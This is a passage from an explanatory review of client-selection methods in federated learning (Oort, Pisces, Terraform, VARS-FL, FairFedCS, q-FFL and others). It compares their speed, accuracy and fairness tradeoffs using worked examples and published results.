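The full FedCLF method also chooses new participants only when the shared model's accuracy drops. In the moderately uneven case, it did so in 43 of the 100 rounds. On the most uneven data, it was up to 16% more accurate than random selection and about 5% more accurate than Oort. Wijethilake and colleagues didn't plot accuracy against training time, so the effect on time-to-accuracy is unknown. Calibration also doesn't help with the three clients in the example, whose losses are equally high and equally misleading as a guide to value.

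### Measuring changes to the model

Terraform, a method by Balivada and colleagues, measures how much training on a client's data changes the model. It uses only the final layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a category. A large change suggests that the client's data differ from what the model has learned so far.

Each round starts with a random group of clients. They train, and each reports how much its final layer changed and how many examples it has. The server sorts the clients by the size of the change and splits the list in two where the values within each part are most alike. To limit the influence of outliers, it considers only split points in the middle half of the list. The clients with the larger changes then train again, and the process repeats until fewer than a set number remain, usually four.

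Suppose eight clients with the same number of examples report changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. The server splits the list between 1.1 and 2.9, and the last four clients train again. Another split would leave fewer than four clients, so the round ends.

Terraform had the highest accuracy on all of these datasets:

| Dataset | Random | Power-of-Choice | Oort | Terraform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
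| CIFAR-10, least uneven split | 67.8% | 47.8% | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 categories) | 15.3% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photos, 200 categories) | 35.4% | 34.3% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 81.3% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 83.4% |

The advertised gain of 47% is the relative difference between Terraform and Oort on CIFAR-100, or 7.8 percentage points in absolute terms. On the other three datasets, Oort did slightly worse than random selection.

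Part of Terraform's lead may come from extra training, because one of its rounds can include several training passes. In tests that started each round with only five clients, too few for retraining, Terraform's accuracy was identical to random selection's. The choice of measure also seems to matter. When Balivada and colleagues replaced only Terraform's final-layer change with the loss, accuracy fell on both datasets they tried.

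In the three-client example, the unpredictable client would probably change the final layer only slightly, since the effects of its photos largely cancel out. The mislabelled client would still change the layer a lot, and Terraform would make that client train again.

*HeteRo-Select* (Masud, Jahin and Hasan, 2025) combines the loss with the direction of a client's last update. A client scores higher if that update pointed away from the average update, and also if the client has trained rarely or not recently. In a single run on CIFAR-10, the complete score gave a final accuracy of 73.0%. Removing the loss lowered this only to 72.7%, while removing the direction lowered it to 71.1%, because selection then narrowed to a few clients with high losses. But an unusual direction can come from wrong labels as easily as from a rare class.

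### Testing each update on the server

Lakas and Ferrag (2026), in *VARS-FL*, argue that a client's loss reflects how badly the model fits that client, which may have little to do with what would help everyone else. In their method, the server has its own set of labelled examples, called a validation set, and tests every returned model on it:

validation gain = loss before the client's training − loss after it

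Negative gains count as zero. Suppose the shared model has a loss of 0.90 on the validation set, and three participants return models with losses of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.95. Their gains are 0.10, 0.02 and 0. The server divides each gain by the largest one in the round and replaces the zero with a small minimum, so the scores are 1, 0.2 and that minimum.

One round is a noisy test, so the server calculates a client's reputation by averaging its last five scores and multiplying the result by log(1 + number of times the client has taken part). After 15 rounds of random selection, the clients with the best reputations get 70% of the places, and the server fills the rest at random. Experience can outweigh quality because of the logarithmic factor. A client that averages 0.5 over ten rounds has a reputation of 1.20, while one that averages 0.9 over two rounds has 0.99.

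Lakas and Ferrag trained a model to recognise 14 kinds of cyberattack and normal traffic in data from industrial devices. They had 100 clients, some with only one kind of traffic, and selected 10 per round for 100 rounds. They ran every method three times:

| Method | Average accuracy | Rounds to 80% accuracy in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.7% | 99, not reached, not reached |
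| Oort | 68.7% | not reached in any run |
| Power-of-Choice | 79.3% | 99, 93, 67 |
| VARS-FL | 81.9% | 63, 60, 58 |

In the run that Lakas and Ferrag report in detail, VARS-FL detected 64% of ransomware traffic, compared with 39% under random selection. But it detected only 79% of backdoor attacks, compared with 90% under random selection. Lakas and Ferrag explain that the model already recognised backdoor attacks well, so clients with examples of them improved it little and were selected less often. Oort did better than VARS-FL on some attacks but missed every backdoor attack.

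The server can use validation gain to distinguish the three example clients. The mislabelled client makes the model worse on correctly labelled photos, the unpredictable client adds nothing useful, and the rare-class client can improve the model. This works only if the validation set includes the rare class. Otherwise, the server may give its most valuable client a score near zero, a limit Lakas and Ferrag acknowledge. A client with photos of only one category might also return a model that has become worse at the other nine. Its score would then be low even if its update would help once averaged with others.

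The validation set can be fairly small. When Lakas and Ferrag cut theirs from 110,407 examples to 2,250, or 150 for each kind of traffic, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.6%. Precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, fell more, from 80.3% to 73.9%. Both sets came from the same dataset as the clients' data. If a server has to collect its own examples, they may not match the clients' data as closely.

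Clients do no extra work under this method, but the server needs access to each client's individual model, which secure aggregation prevents. With the larger validation set, the server also has to run about 1.1 million tests per round, one for each pairing of an example with a participant. That is easy for the model in this experiment, which has only 16,463 parameters, but larger models require more computation.

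| Measure | Who computes it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm of every example (ideal rule) | Client | A separate, slow pass over all its examples whenever the model changes |
| Root-mean-square loss (Oort) | Client, while training | Almost none |
| Current average loss (Power-of-Choice) | Every candidate | A model download and a pass over its examples, even if it isn't selected |
| Loss on one batch (Power-of-Choice, cheaper version) | Every candidate | A model download and one batch |
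| Last reported loss (Power-of-Choice, cheapest version) | Participant, while training | Almost none |
| Calibrated loss (FedCLF) | Client computes the loss, server corrects it | One evaluation of the shared model per round |
| Loss and update direction (HeteRo-Select) | Client computes the loss, server compares directions | Eight batches on every client in every round |
| Size of final-layer change (Terraform) | Client, while training | Almost none to measure, but some clients train several times per round |
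| Validation gain (VARS-FL) | Server | A labelled validation set and one pass over it for every participant |

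## Combining speed and data quality in Oort

The client with the most useful data may also be the slowest, and a high loss says nothing about how long the server will have to wait. Oort, the selection method of Lai and colleagues, therefore multiplies a client's statistical utility by a penalty for slowness:

utility score = statistical utility × (T / t)^α, if t is longer than T

Here t is the time the client took in earlier rounds, T is the server's current target for round length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Lai and colleagues used α = 2. A client that finishes within T keeps its full statistical utility. Finishing sooner earns it no bonus, because that wouldn't shorten the round.

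Suppose client A has a statistical utility of 300 and takes 40 seconds, while client B has a statistical utility of 500 and takes 120 seconds. If T is 60 seconds, A keeps its score of 300 and B's falls to 500 × (60 / 120)² = 125, so A ranks higher. If T is 100 seconds, B scores 500 × (100 / 120)² = 347 and ranks above A. Their scores are equal when T is about 93 seconds.

Lai and colleagues wanted to maximize statistical utility per second. An α of 1 would match that aim, since a slow client's score would halve when its time doubled. With the default α of 2, the score falls to a quarter, which penalizes slowness more than the aim requires. A very large α would turn T into a strict deadline like the one in FedCS.

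### The pacer

If T stayed short throughout training, the server would keep choosing the same fast clients even after the model had learned most of what it could from their data. Oort's pacer prevents this by lengthening T. It adds up the statistical utility of all participants over the last 20 rounds and, if the total is lower than in the 20 rounds before, raises T by a fixed step. With a step of 20 seconds, T would go from 60 to 80, where client B scores 222, and then to 100, where B scores higher than A.

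The total is a crude signal because losses fall whenever training goes well, so it can drop even while the fast clients still have plenty of useful data. The published algorithm also never lowers T after raising it, so rounds tend to get longer as training continues.

### Sampling near the cut-off

Most of the server's scores are based on losses from earlier rounds, so their exact order means little. Oort therefore chooses at random among the high scorers. If three places are open to clients it already knows, it finds the third-highest score, shortlists every client that scores at least 95% of it, and draws three of them with probability proportional to their scores.

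Suppose A and B compete with four fast clients that score 400, 290, 286 and 200. When T is 100 seconds, the third-highest score is A's 300, and the cut-off is 285. Five clients pass, including both A and B. When T is 60 seconds, the third-highest score is 290 and the cut-off is about 276. B scores 125, so it cannot be chosen. The penalty can therefore exclude a slow client until the pacer raises T.

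A client that has been absent for a long time gets a bonus, which the server adds to its statistical utility before applying the speed penalty:

bonus = √(0.1 × log(current round) / last round in which the client took part)

In round 200, a client last seen in round 10 gets a bonus of 0.23, and one last seen in round 190 gets 0.05. Bonuses this small can't change a ranking in which utilities run into the hundreds. The bonus can work only if the server first rescales the utilities, a step that the published algorithm doesn't list. The formula also gives different bonuses for the same length of absence. A client last seen in round 150 gets 0.06 in round 340, although it has been away for 190 rounds, as long as the client that got 0.23.

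### Trying new clients

The server has no loss value for a client that has never trained, so it reserves part of each round for untried clients. Their share starts at 90% and shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per round until it reaches about 20%, after 75 rounds. Among untried clients, Oort prefers those likely to be fast, judging by phone model, for example. So a slow phone may wait a long time for its first turn, even if its data is useful.

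The fraction of clients the server tries depends on the size of the population. If these shares apply to 130 invitations a round, the server tries about 4,600 new clients in the first 75 rounds and 26 a round after that. It would try everyone in a population of 2,618 within about 30 rounds. In a population of 1.66 million, it would have tried fewer than 1% of clients after 500 rounds, and it would have scores only for those.

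### Gains over random selection

Lai and colleagues tested Oort on clients emulated with 68 graphics processors. They took computing and connection speeds from measurements of real mobile devices and kept each dataset's natural division among clients, such as one client per author. In each round the server invited 130 participants and kept the first 100 updates it received. Random selection followed the same procedure, so the results measure what Oort adds to over-selection.

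They combined each selection method with two training methods, FedProx and YoGi. YoGi changes how the server applies the combined update. The target was the best accuracy that FedProx reached with random selection, and each result is an average of five runs. In this table, the columns for rounds and round length split up the speedup with FedProx:

| Dataset | Clients | Model | Fewer rounds | Shorter rounds | Total speedup, FedProx | Total speedup, YoGi |
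|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech (spoken commands) | 2,618 | ResNet-34 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| OpenImage-Easy (photos, 60 categories) | 14,477 | MobileNet | 3.8× | 3.2× | 12.1× | 5.7× |
| OpenImage-Easy | 14,477 | ShuffleNet | 2.5× | 3.5× | 8.8× | 5.1× |
| OpenImage (photos, 600 categories) | 14,477 | MobileNet | 4.2× | 3.1× | 13.0× | 3.3× |
| OpenImage | 14,477 | ShuffleNet | 4.8× | 2.9× | 14.1× | 5.8× |
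| Stack Overflow (text) | 315,902 | Albert | 2.1× | 4.3× | 9.1× | 7.8× |
| Reddit (text) | 1,660,820 | Albert | 1.3× | 6.4× | 8.4× | 7.3× |

On Reddit, Oort needed 1.3 times fewer rounds and its rounds were 6.4 times shorter, for a speedup of about 8.4 times. Most of the gain on text came from shorter rounds, while on photos Oort saved time through both fewer and shorter rounds. Lai and colleagues explain that photos differ more from client to client than text does, and that the huge text populations contain many fast clients to choose from.

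The widely quoted 14.1-fold speedup comes from the comparison with FedProx. With YoGi, the speedup on the same photos and model was 5.8-fold. YoGi handles uneven data better, so there is less for participant selection to improve. Oort therefore benefits a server that uses random selection and an older training method more than one that has already updated its method.

In one set of runs training ShuffleNet with YoGi on OpenImage, random selection took 36.3 hours to reach the target, while Oort took 5.8. Final accuracy was 57.3% with random selection and 64.2% with Oort. Oort also has a fairness setting that lets developers give up part of this gain to select participants more equally.

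Across both training methods, Oort's final accuracy was 6.6% to 9.8% higher on OpenImage and 1.3% to 2.2% higher on Google Speech. On Reddit, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.1% to 4.4% lower.

### The small gain on Google Speech

Lai and colleagues attribute the small speedup on Google Speech to its small number of clients, 2,618. Each round invites 5% of them, so even random selection invites each client once every 20 rounds on average. A small population also has fewer clients that are both fast and useful.

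Oort's settings may add to the problem. Lai and colleagues sized the pacer's step to cover the completion times of about 2,000 more clients, which is three quarters of those in Google Speech. T starts at one step, so the speed penalty would hardly affect any clients except the slowest quarter, which over-selection already tends to leave out.

However, population size can't be the whole explanation. OpenImage has less than a hundredth as many clients as Reddit, yet most of its speedups with FedProx were larger. The datasets also differ in task, model and how unevenly the data are spread, and Lai and colleagues didn't vary the number of clients within one dataset.

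### Removing the pacer or the speed term

Lai and colleagues also ran Oort with parts switched off, using YoGi on the photos and the Reddit text. Without the pacer, the model learned just as quickly at first. But T stayed fixed, so the server kept suppressing slow clients with useful data, and the model stopped improving too early. The full version's final model was 2.4% to 3.1% more accurate.

When α was set to 0 to remove the speed term, the server chose participants by statistical utility alone. This version needed the fewest rounds and ended about as accurate as full Oort, but its rounds were so long that it took more time overall. The speed term therefore saves time but lowers accuracy somewhat, and the pacer recovers most of the loss later in training.

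Full Oort came fairly close to the hypothetical case of evenly spread data, needing less than twice as many rounds and ending 2.7% to 3.3% less accurate.

The exact value of α made little difference in these tests as long as it wasn't zero. A harsher penalty keeps out more high-utility clients, so total utility falls sooner, and the pacer responds by raising T more often.

### When slow clients hold the best data

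Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pisces*, found a case in which α matters a great deal. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 clients, 5 per round. Most clients were fast and a few were extremely slow. The slow ones had more examples and a more even mix of digits, so speed and data quality pulled in opposite directions. These are the times to 95% accuracy:

| Selection | Time |
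|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 min |
| Oort, α = 2 | 49.1 min |
| Oort, α = 1.5 | 29.5 min |
| Oort, α = 1 | 26.4 min |
| Oort, α = 0.5 | 20.1 min |
| Oort, α = 0 | 15.2 min |

With its default setting, Oort took 2.7 times as long as random selection. It beat random selection only when it ignored speed. The formula for the clients' delays would make the slowest client take about 36 times as long as the fastest. If T equals the fastest client's time, the slowest client keeps less than a thousandth of its statistical utility when α is 2 and about a sixth when α is 0.5.

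Jiang and colleagues built this case to expose the weakness, and it uses only 20 clients, far fewer than Oort was designed for. The pattern is still plausible, because a client with more examples takes longer to train on them. The pacer should have helped by raising T, but it needs two 20-round windows to make a comparison, which may be too slow for a short training run.

### Training without waiting in Pisces

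Pisces removes the conflict between speed and data quality by training asynchronously, so a slow client with good data doesn't hold up the others. The server keeps a fixed number of clients, such as 20, training at once and starts another whenever one finishes.

The drawback is that slow clients return stale updates. Suppose a client downloads version 10 of the model and returns its update when the server has reached version 14. Its staleness is 4, and its update may correct errors that the model no longer makes. Pisces replaces Oort's speed penalty with a discount for expected staleness:

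score = statistical utility / (expected staleness + 1)^β

The default β is 0.5, and the server estimates a client's staleness from its recent updates. If the model changes once a minute, client B, which takes 120 seconds, would have a staleness of about 2 and a score of 500 / √3 = 289. Client A would have a staleness of 0 and its score would stay at 300. B still ranks slightly below A, but its score is well above the 125 that Oort would give it with T at 60 seconds. Pisces then picks the clients with the highest scores directly.

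Pisces also limits staleness by controlling how often the model changes. The server divides the expected time of the slowest running client by a chosen limit, and the result is the minimum time between updates. If that client needs 120 seconds and the limit is 20, updates must be at least 6 seconds apart. No more than 20 updates can then happen while any client trains, provided the server predicts the times correctly.

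Jiang and colleagues compared Pisces with Oort and with FedBuff, an asynchronous method that selects clients at random and updates the model after a fixed number of replies. They emulated 200 clients and assigned speed independently of data quality, so this test didn't build in the conflict that hurt Oort before. They also tested Pisces with random selection and with the staleness discount switched off. The table gives minutes to the target:

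| Dataset and target | Oort | FedBuff | Pisces | Pisces, random selection | Pisces, no staleness discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 97.8% accuracy | 12.8 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting), 60.0% accuracy | 16.0 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 65.1% accuracy | 40.3 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Stack Overflow, perplexity of 800 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 25.0 | about 66 | about 30 |

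Pisces was 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast as Oort. FedBuff, which chooses clients without regard to their data, also beat Oort on all four datasets, though only narrowly on Stack Overflow. In this test, not waiting for slow clients helped more than choosing clients well. But the emulated delays strongly favoured asynchronous training, because by the stated formula the slowest of 200 clients would take almost 600 times as long as the fastest.

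Client selection still mattered when the server no longer waited for slow clients. With random selection, Pisces was slower than FedBuff on every dataset, so its lead over FedBuff came from choosing clients by their data. Its method of timing updates gave no advantage by itself when clients differed in speed by this much, but it helped when Jiang and colleagues made the differences larger.

### The cost of stale updates

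When the server ignored staleness in choosing participants, training took between 15% and 65% longer on the image datasets, as the last column of the table shows. Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that remains after training, and one part of it grows with the square of the staleness limit. Raising the staleness limit from 2 to 20 makes this part 80 times as large, although the actual error may be well below the bound.

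Running more clients at once makes updates more stale and uses more resources. In tests of FedBuff with 20 clients, training got faster until about 15 were running at once, then slowed down. Running all the clients at once was at most 1.5 times as fast as running a quarter of them, but used 3.6 to 6.7 times the resources. Pisces, limited to running 20 of 200 clients at once, needed 15% to 35% less network traffic than Oort to reach three of the four targets and 12% more to reach the fourth.

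Asynchronous training also makes differential privacy harder to apply, because many methods require the server to control exactly which clients contribute to an update, and an asynchronous server can't. Jiang and colleagues point to a newer method that doesn't need this control, but they leave combining it with Pisces for future work.

Selecting clients more often also gives a client with misleading losses more chances to be chosen. If a client has a 1% chance each time, selecting once a minute gives it a 5% chance of taking part within five minutes. Selecting every five seconds raises that to 45%. Pisces therefore groups the losses of clients that started from similar versions of the model and removes clients whose losses are repeatedly outliers. This raised final accuracy when 5% to 20% of clients had wrong labels, but it could also remove a client whose losses are outliers because it has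 a rare category of data.

### How Oort's lead has held

In comparisons from 2026, Oort no longer has a clear lead over random selection. Balivada and colleagues tested both with federated averaging in 14 settings, and Oort was more accurate in seven and less accurate in seven. Its accuracy ranged from 3.4 percentage points above random selection to 12.8 points below. Both extremes were on clothing images, and the 12.8-point deficit occurred when almost every client held a single category.

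Lakas and Ferrag found that Oort can start well and then stall. In one of the runs where it never reached 80% accuracy, it took 26 rounds to reach 75%, compared with 30 for random selection and 20 for Power-of-Choice.

Both studies count rounds or measure accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, so they don't measure the time Oort saves by making rounds shorter. Shorter rounds accounted for most of Oort's speedup on text. The results therefore cast doubt on Oort's choice of data but can't refute the claim about its training time.

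*Fuzzy-FedAvg* reports that Oort finished about 30% sooner than federated averaging with random selection. However, FedProx, which also selects at random, was almost as fast as Oort, so the time saved is hard to attribute to Oort's selection method.

These studies are also small, with between 30 and about 3,600 clients. Oort's own smallest test, with 2,618 clients, produced a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.3 times, so weak results at this scale are unsurprising. Some of Oort's default settings don't make sense with so few clients. For example, Oort stops choosing a client that has taken part more than ten times, so with 10 participants per round, it would run out of clients in a population of 50 after roughly 50 rounds. Results at this scale therefore depend on how the experimenters adapt the settings.

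None of these comparisons repeated the tests with hundreds of thousands of clients, where Oort's speedups with YoGi were largest. The comparisons therefore don't refute those results, but Oort's developers produced them using emulated devices.

Masud and colleagues have more recently also questioned how Oort handles speed. Their method, HeteRo-Select, keeps the loss as a sign of useful data but leaves speed out of the client's score, because clients with under-represented data may also have slow connections. Bandwidth limits only how much of its update a client sends at once, and the client saves the rest for later rounds. When they gave the clients with the highest losses the slowest connections, the model needed only one extra round to reach 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They didn't run Oort under the same conditions, so the size of any advantage over it is unknown.

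Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis (2026) conclude in *Emulating Heterogeneous Client Execution in Federated Learning* that realistic emulation can change which method of handling slow clients looks best. They criticise benchmarks that replay recorded times or assign each client a fixed speed, including FedScale, which supplied the device data for Oort's tests. Their own system runs the actual training under the processor and memory limits of a particular desktop or workstation. They use it to show that a computer able to train a small image model may run out of memory on a language model. Oort's penalty assumes that every client eventually finishes, and it has no value of t for one that can't.

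## Equal turns and equal accuracy for clients

A rule that saves time by preferring some clients gives the others fewer turns. Whether that is unfair depends on what clients ought to share equally. Researchers use three main standards:

- **Equal turns:** every client takes part in the same number of rounds. The usual measures are the variance in rounds joined and Jain's index.
- **Equal burden:** every client spends the same amount of energy and mobile data.
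- **Equal accuracy:** the model works equally well on every client's data. Researchers measure the variance in accuracy across clients, or the accuracy for the worst-served tenth.

Jain's index is the square of the total number of turns, divided by the number of clients times the sum of the squared turns. If four clients have 5 turns each, the variance is 0 and the index is 400 / (4 × 100) = 1. If two clients have 10 turns each and the other two have none, the variance is 25 and the index is 400 / (4 × 200) = 0.5. Doubling everyone's turns quadruples the variance but leaves the index unchanged, so the index is better for comparing training runs of different lengths.

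Clients given equal turns can still bear unequal burdens. In Nishio and Yonetani's simulation, one turn could mean 5 seconds of training for one client and 500 for another. Turns themselves can become unequal when clients are chosen for low consumption. *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) found large differences in the number of turns when clients were selected purely by estimated carbon emissions. A second version set a minimum and maximum number of turns and barred clients from training in consecutive rounds. Every client then trained at least once but fewer than 20 times in 100 rounds. In *DisC* (2026), a method for clients that share a wireless channel, giving more weight to equal participation raised energy use and slightly lowered accuracy.

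### Why equal turns can leave accuracy unequal

Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client's loss is the squared distance between that parameter and the best value for the client's data. The best value is 0 for clients A and B and 3 for client C. All three clients have the same number of examples.

| Turns for A, B and C | Parameter | Loss for A and B | Loss for C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
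| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

When all clients get equal turns, the model's loss is much higher for C than for the others because C is outnumbered. Giving C twice as many turns makes the losses equal. Favoring high-loss clients also tends to equalize the losses, because C gets more turns until its loss falls to the level of the others.

The model improves for C but gets worse for A and B, and the average loss rises from 2.00 to 2.25. This is a small example of the lasting bias that Cho and colleagues derived for Power-of-Choice. The tradeoff may be worthwhile if C's users write in a minority dialect. If C's labels are wrong, A and B get a worse model and nobody benefits.

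### Oort's fairness setting

Lai and colleagues let developers choose how far Oort should even out participation. A weight f between 0 and 1 mixes the utility score, which combines data value and speed, with a term that favours clients that have done little so far:

mixed score = (1 − f) × utility score + f × (highest resource use of any client − this client's resource use)

Suppose the utility score and the fairness term both run from 0 to 1. Client A has a utility score of 0.9 but has trained often, so its fairness term is 0.2. Client B has a utility score of 0.3 and a fairness term of 0.9. At f = 0.25, A leads 0.725 to 0.45. At f = 0.5, B leads 0.60 to 0.55.

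Lai and colleagues tested the setting on the OpenImage photos, training ShuffleNet with YoGi and aiming for equal numbers of rounds:

| Selection | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy | Variance in rounds joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% | 0.39 |
| Oort, f = 0 | 5.8 | 64.2% | 6.52 |
| Oort, f = 0.25 | 6.1 | 62.4% | 5.10 |
| Oort, f = 0.5 | 13.1 | 59.7% | 2.03 |
| Oort, f = 0.75 | 25.4 | 58.6% | 0.65 |
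| Oort, f = 1 | 30.1 | 57.2% | 0.31 |

The price of equality rises steeply along the way:

| Change in f | Extra hours | Accuracy lost (points) | Fall in variance | Extra hours per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 3.07 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 1.38 | 8.9 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 13.8 |

The first step adds only 18 minutes, but it also lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, and the variance is still 13 times as high as under random selection. At f = 0.5, Oort is still 2.8 times as fast as random selection, with about five times the variance.

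At f = 1, Oort ignores utility scores, yet it reaches the target 17% sooner than random selection, with slightly more equal turns and almost the same final accuracy. Lai and colleagues explain that Oort still tries fast clients first, which shortens the early rounds. The experiment measured only the model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether giving clients more equal turns helped those for whom the model was least accurate.

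### Virtual queues

Oort's fairness weight doesn't promise any client a particular number of turns. A virtual queue can, at least in the long run. Despite the name, it is a tally of the turns the server owes a client. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, update it after every round:

new tally = max(0, old tally + β − x)

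β is the share of rounds the server guarantees to each client, and x is 1 if the client has just trained and 0 otherwise. After T rounds, the tally is at least β × T minus the client's turns. If the tally stays small compared with T, the client must have had close to β × T turns or more.

To keep the tallies from growing without limit, the server uses Lyapunov optimisation, a technique from control theory that turns a long-run requirement into a choice it can make each round. In their method, RBCS-F, the server picks the group with the lowest value of:

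V × length of the round − sum of the group's tallies

V sets how much speed matters. Suppose β is 0.15 and only one client is slow, adding 2 seconds to any round it joins. The fast clients train often, so their tallies stay near zero. The slow client's tally grows by 0.15 per round, and it gets a turn once the tally exceeds 2 × V. It waits 14 rounds at V = 1 and 267 at V = 20. If eight equally slow clients could fill a round together, they would share the 2-second delay, and their wait at V = 20 would drop to 34 rounds.

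The guarantee holds for any V, but only over an unlimited number of rounds. A training run that stops after 200 rounds could end before the lone slow client has trained at all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulation of 40 clients, the tallies took longer to level off when V was higher.

The experiments also used clothing images and CIFAR-10 photos. Fairer settings generally ended with higher accuracy but took longer, and random selection had the highest final accuracy. In two of the three CIFAR-10 tests, V = 20 was faster throughout than V = 50. Rounds were shorter at V = 50, but training took more of them.

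### Following a neglected client through FairFedCS

RBCS-F owes every client the same number of turns. FairFedCS, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning*, introduced, owes more turns to clients with a better record. It calculates a reputation from past rounds:

reputation = (helpful rounds + 1) / (helpful rounds + harmful rounds + 2)

A round counts as helpful if the client's update, combined with those of the other participants, improved the model or did it no harm. The server estimates this effect with its own test data, so it needs to see each client's model separately, as in VARS-FL.

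In their tests, 4 of 40 clients trained per round, which gives these rules:

new tally = max(0, old tally + 0.1 × reputation), if the client didn't train

new tally = max(0, old tally − 1), if it did

score = 0.6 × reputation + tally

The four clients with the highest scores train. A client with one helpful round and three harmful ones has a reputation of 2 / 6 = 0.33, so it scores 0.20 when its tally is zero. If it needs a score above 0.70 to train, it misses out, and its tally grows by 0.033 each round. After 16 rounds its tally is 0.53 and its score is 0.73, so it trains and its tally returns to zero.

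If the update is helpful, the client's reputation rises to 0.43 and it next waits 11 rounds; if the update is harmful, its reputation falls to 0.29 and it waits 19. A client with a reputation of 0.8 would wait only three rounds. No client falls permanently below a threshold, so one that starts badly, perhaps because its examples are hard, can recover.

Shi and colleagues gave many clients noisy data and repeated each experiment 20 times. Their fairness measure divides each client's turns by the quality of its data before applying Jain's formula. A client with half the data quality should therefore get half the turns. These are the results without a minority class:

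| Selection | Fairness, clothing images | Accuracy, clothing images | Fairness, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 86.6% | 0.545 | 54.0% |
| Highest reputation only | 0.236 | 85.2% | 0.205 | 47.7% |
| RBCS-F | 0.559 | 85.7% | 0.566 | 52.0% |
| FairFedCS | 0.776 | 87.4% | 0.764 | 56.2% |

Choosing only the clients with the best reputations gave the lowest accuracy, so there is reason to spread turns among more clients even if accuracy is the only goal. The fairness scores depend on how fairness is defined. Random selection gives clients nearly equal turns but scores only about 0.55, because equal turns count as unfair under this measure when data quality differs. FairFedCS scores well partly because its design is based on the same idea of fairness as the measure.

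When Shi and colleagues replaced the method's original tally with RBCS-F's, fairness on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.764 to 0.591, while accuracy rose slightly, to 56.4%. On the clothing images, the original tally gave higher accuracy, by up to 2.5 points when only three clients had examples of one category.

### Changing the objective with q-FFL

All of these methods change who trains. q-FFL, from Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, changes what the training tries to minimise and leaves selection random:

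objective = Σ p_k × F_k^(q + 1) / (q + 1)

F_k is the model's average loss on client k's data, and p_k is the client's weight, usually its share of all examples. At q = 0, this is the ordinary weighted average of the losses. For larger q, each client's influence on the model is multiplied by F_k^q. At q = 1, for example, a loss of 4 quadruples a client's influence and a loss of 1 leaves it unchanged.

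In the three-client example, setting q = 1 moves the parameter from 1.0 to 1.33. C's loss falls from 4.00 to 2.80, while A's and B's losses each rise from 1.00 to 1.76. All three clients still have equal turns. As q grows, the parameter approaches 1.5, where the losses are equal.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with a tuned value of q on four datasets:

| Dataset | q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth | Variance |
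|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 0 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 291 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.7% | 69.9% | 94.0% | 48 |
| Mood of tweets | 0 | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100% | 697 |
| Mood of tweets | 1 | 66.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 509 |
| Shakespeare's text | 0 | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 82 |
| Shakespeare's text | 0.001 | 52.1% | 42.1% | 69.0% | 54 |

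On the vehicle data, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients rose by 27 points, while the best-served tenth lost less than 2. Average accuracy barely changed, so it would not have reflected the improvement. Useful values of q range from 0.001 to 5, so developers have to tune q for each task.

Li and colleagues also tried giving every client the same chance of selection, however much data it had. This made accuracy more even across clients than q-FFL did on the training examples, but less even on new examples. They suggest that the model overfitted to clients with very little data, which were selected as often as the others.

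The two approaches can work together. Cho and colleagues propose, as future work, ranking candidates in Power-of-Choice by the q-FFL version of the loss.

### Fixed limits in FairEquityFL

A server can also enforce fairly equal turns with simple limits. *FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), designed for networks of vehicles, sets a maximum number of turns per client and a minimum and maximum gap between them. If the gaps are 3 and 15 rounds, a client that trains in round 20 can't return before round 23 and gets priority from round 36. At regular intervals, the server reserves places for clients that have never trained. It fills the remaining places at random and temporarily suspends clients linked to sharp drops in accuracy or unusual changes in loss.

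Over 100 rounds on the FEMNIST handwriting data, FairEquityFL scored 0.816 on the quality-adjusted Jain's index, compared with 0.539 for federated averaging with random selection. Its accuracy peaked at 70.9% after 2.23 hours, while federated averaging peaked at 57.7% after 2.59 hours. Newt, an informed selection method, was much closer to FairEquityFL on accuracy and time, with 67.3% after 2.26 hours, but its fairness score was only 0.510.

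These results don't isolate the benefit of equal turns, because Islam and colleagues didn't test the limits without the suspensions. The fairness scores also vary for reasons other than the selection rule. FedProx selects clients at random too, but it scored only 0.398. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that suspending clients makes participation less equal, but they accept this for the sake of security.

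### When the fastest clients keep changing

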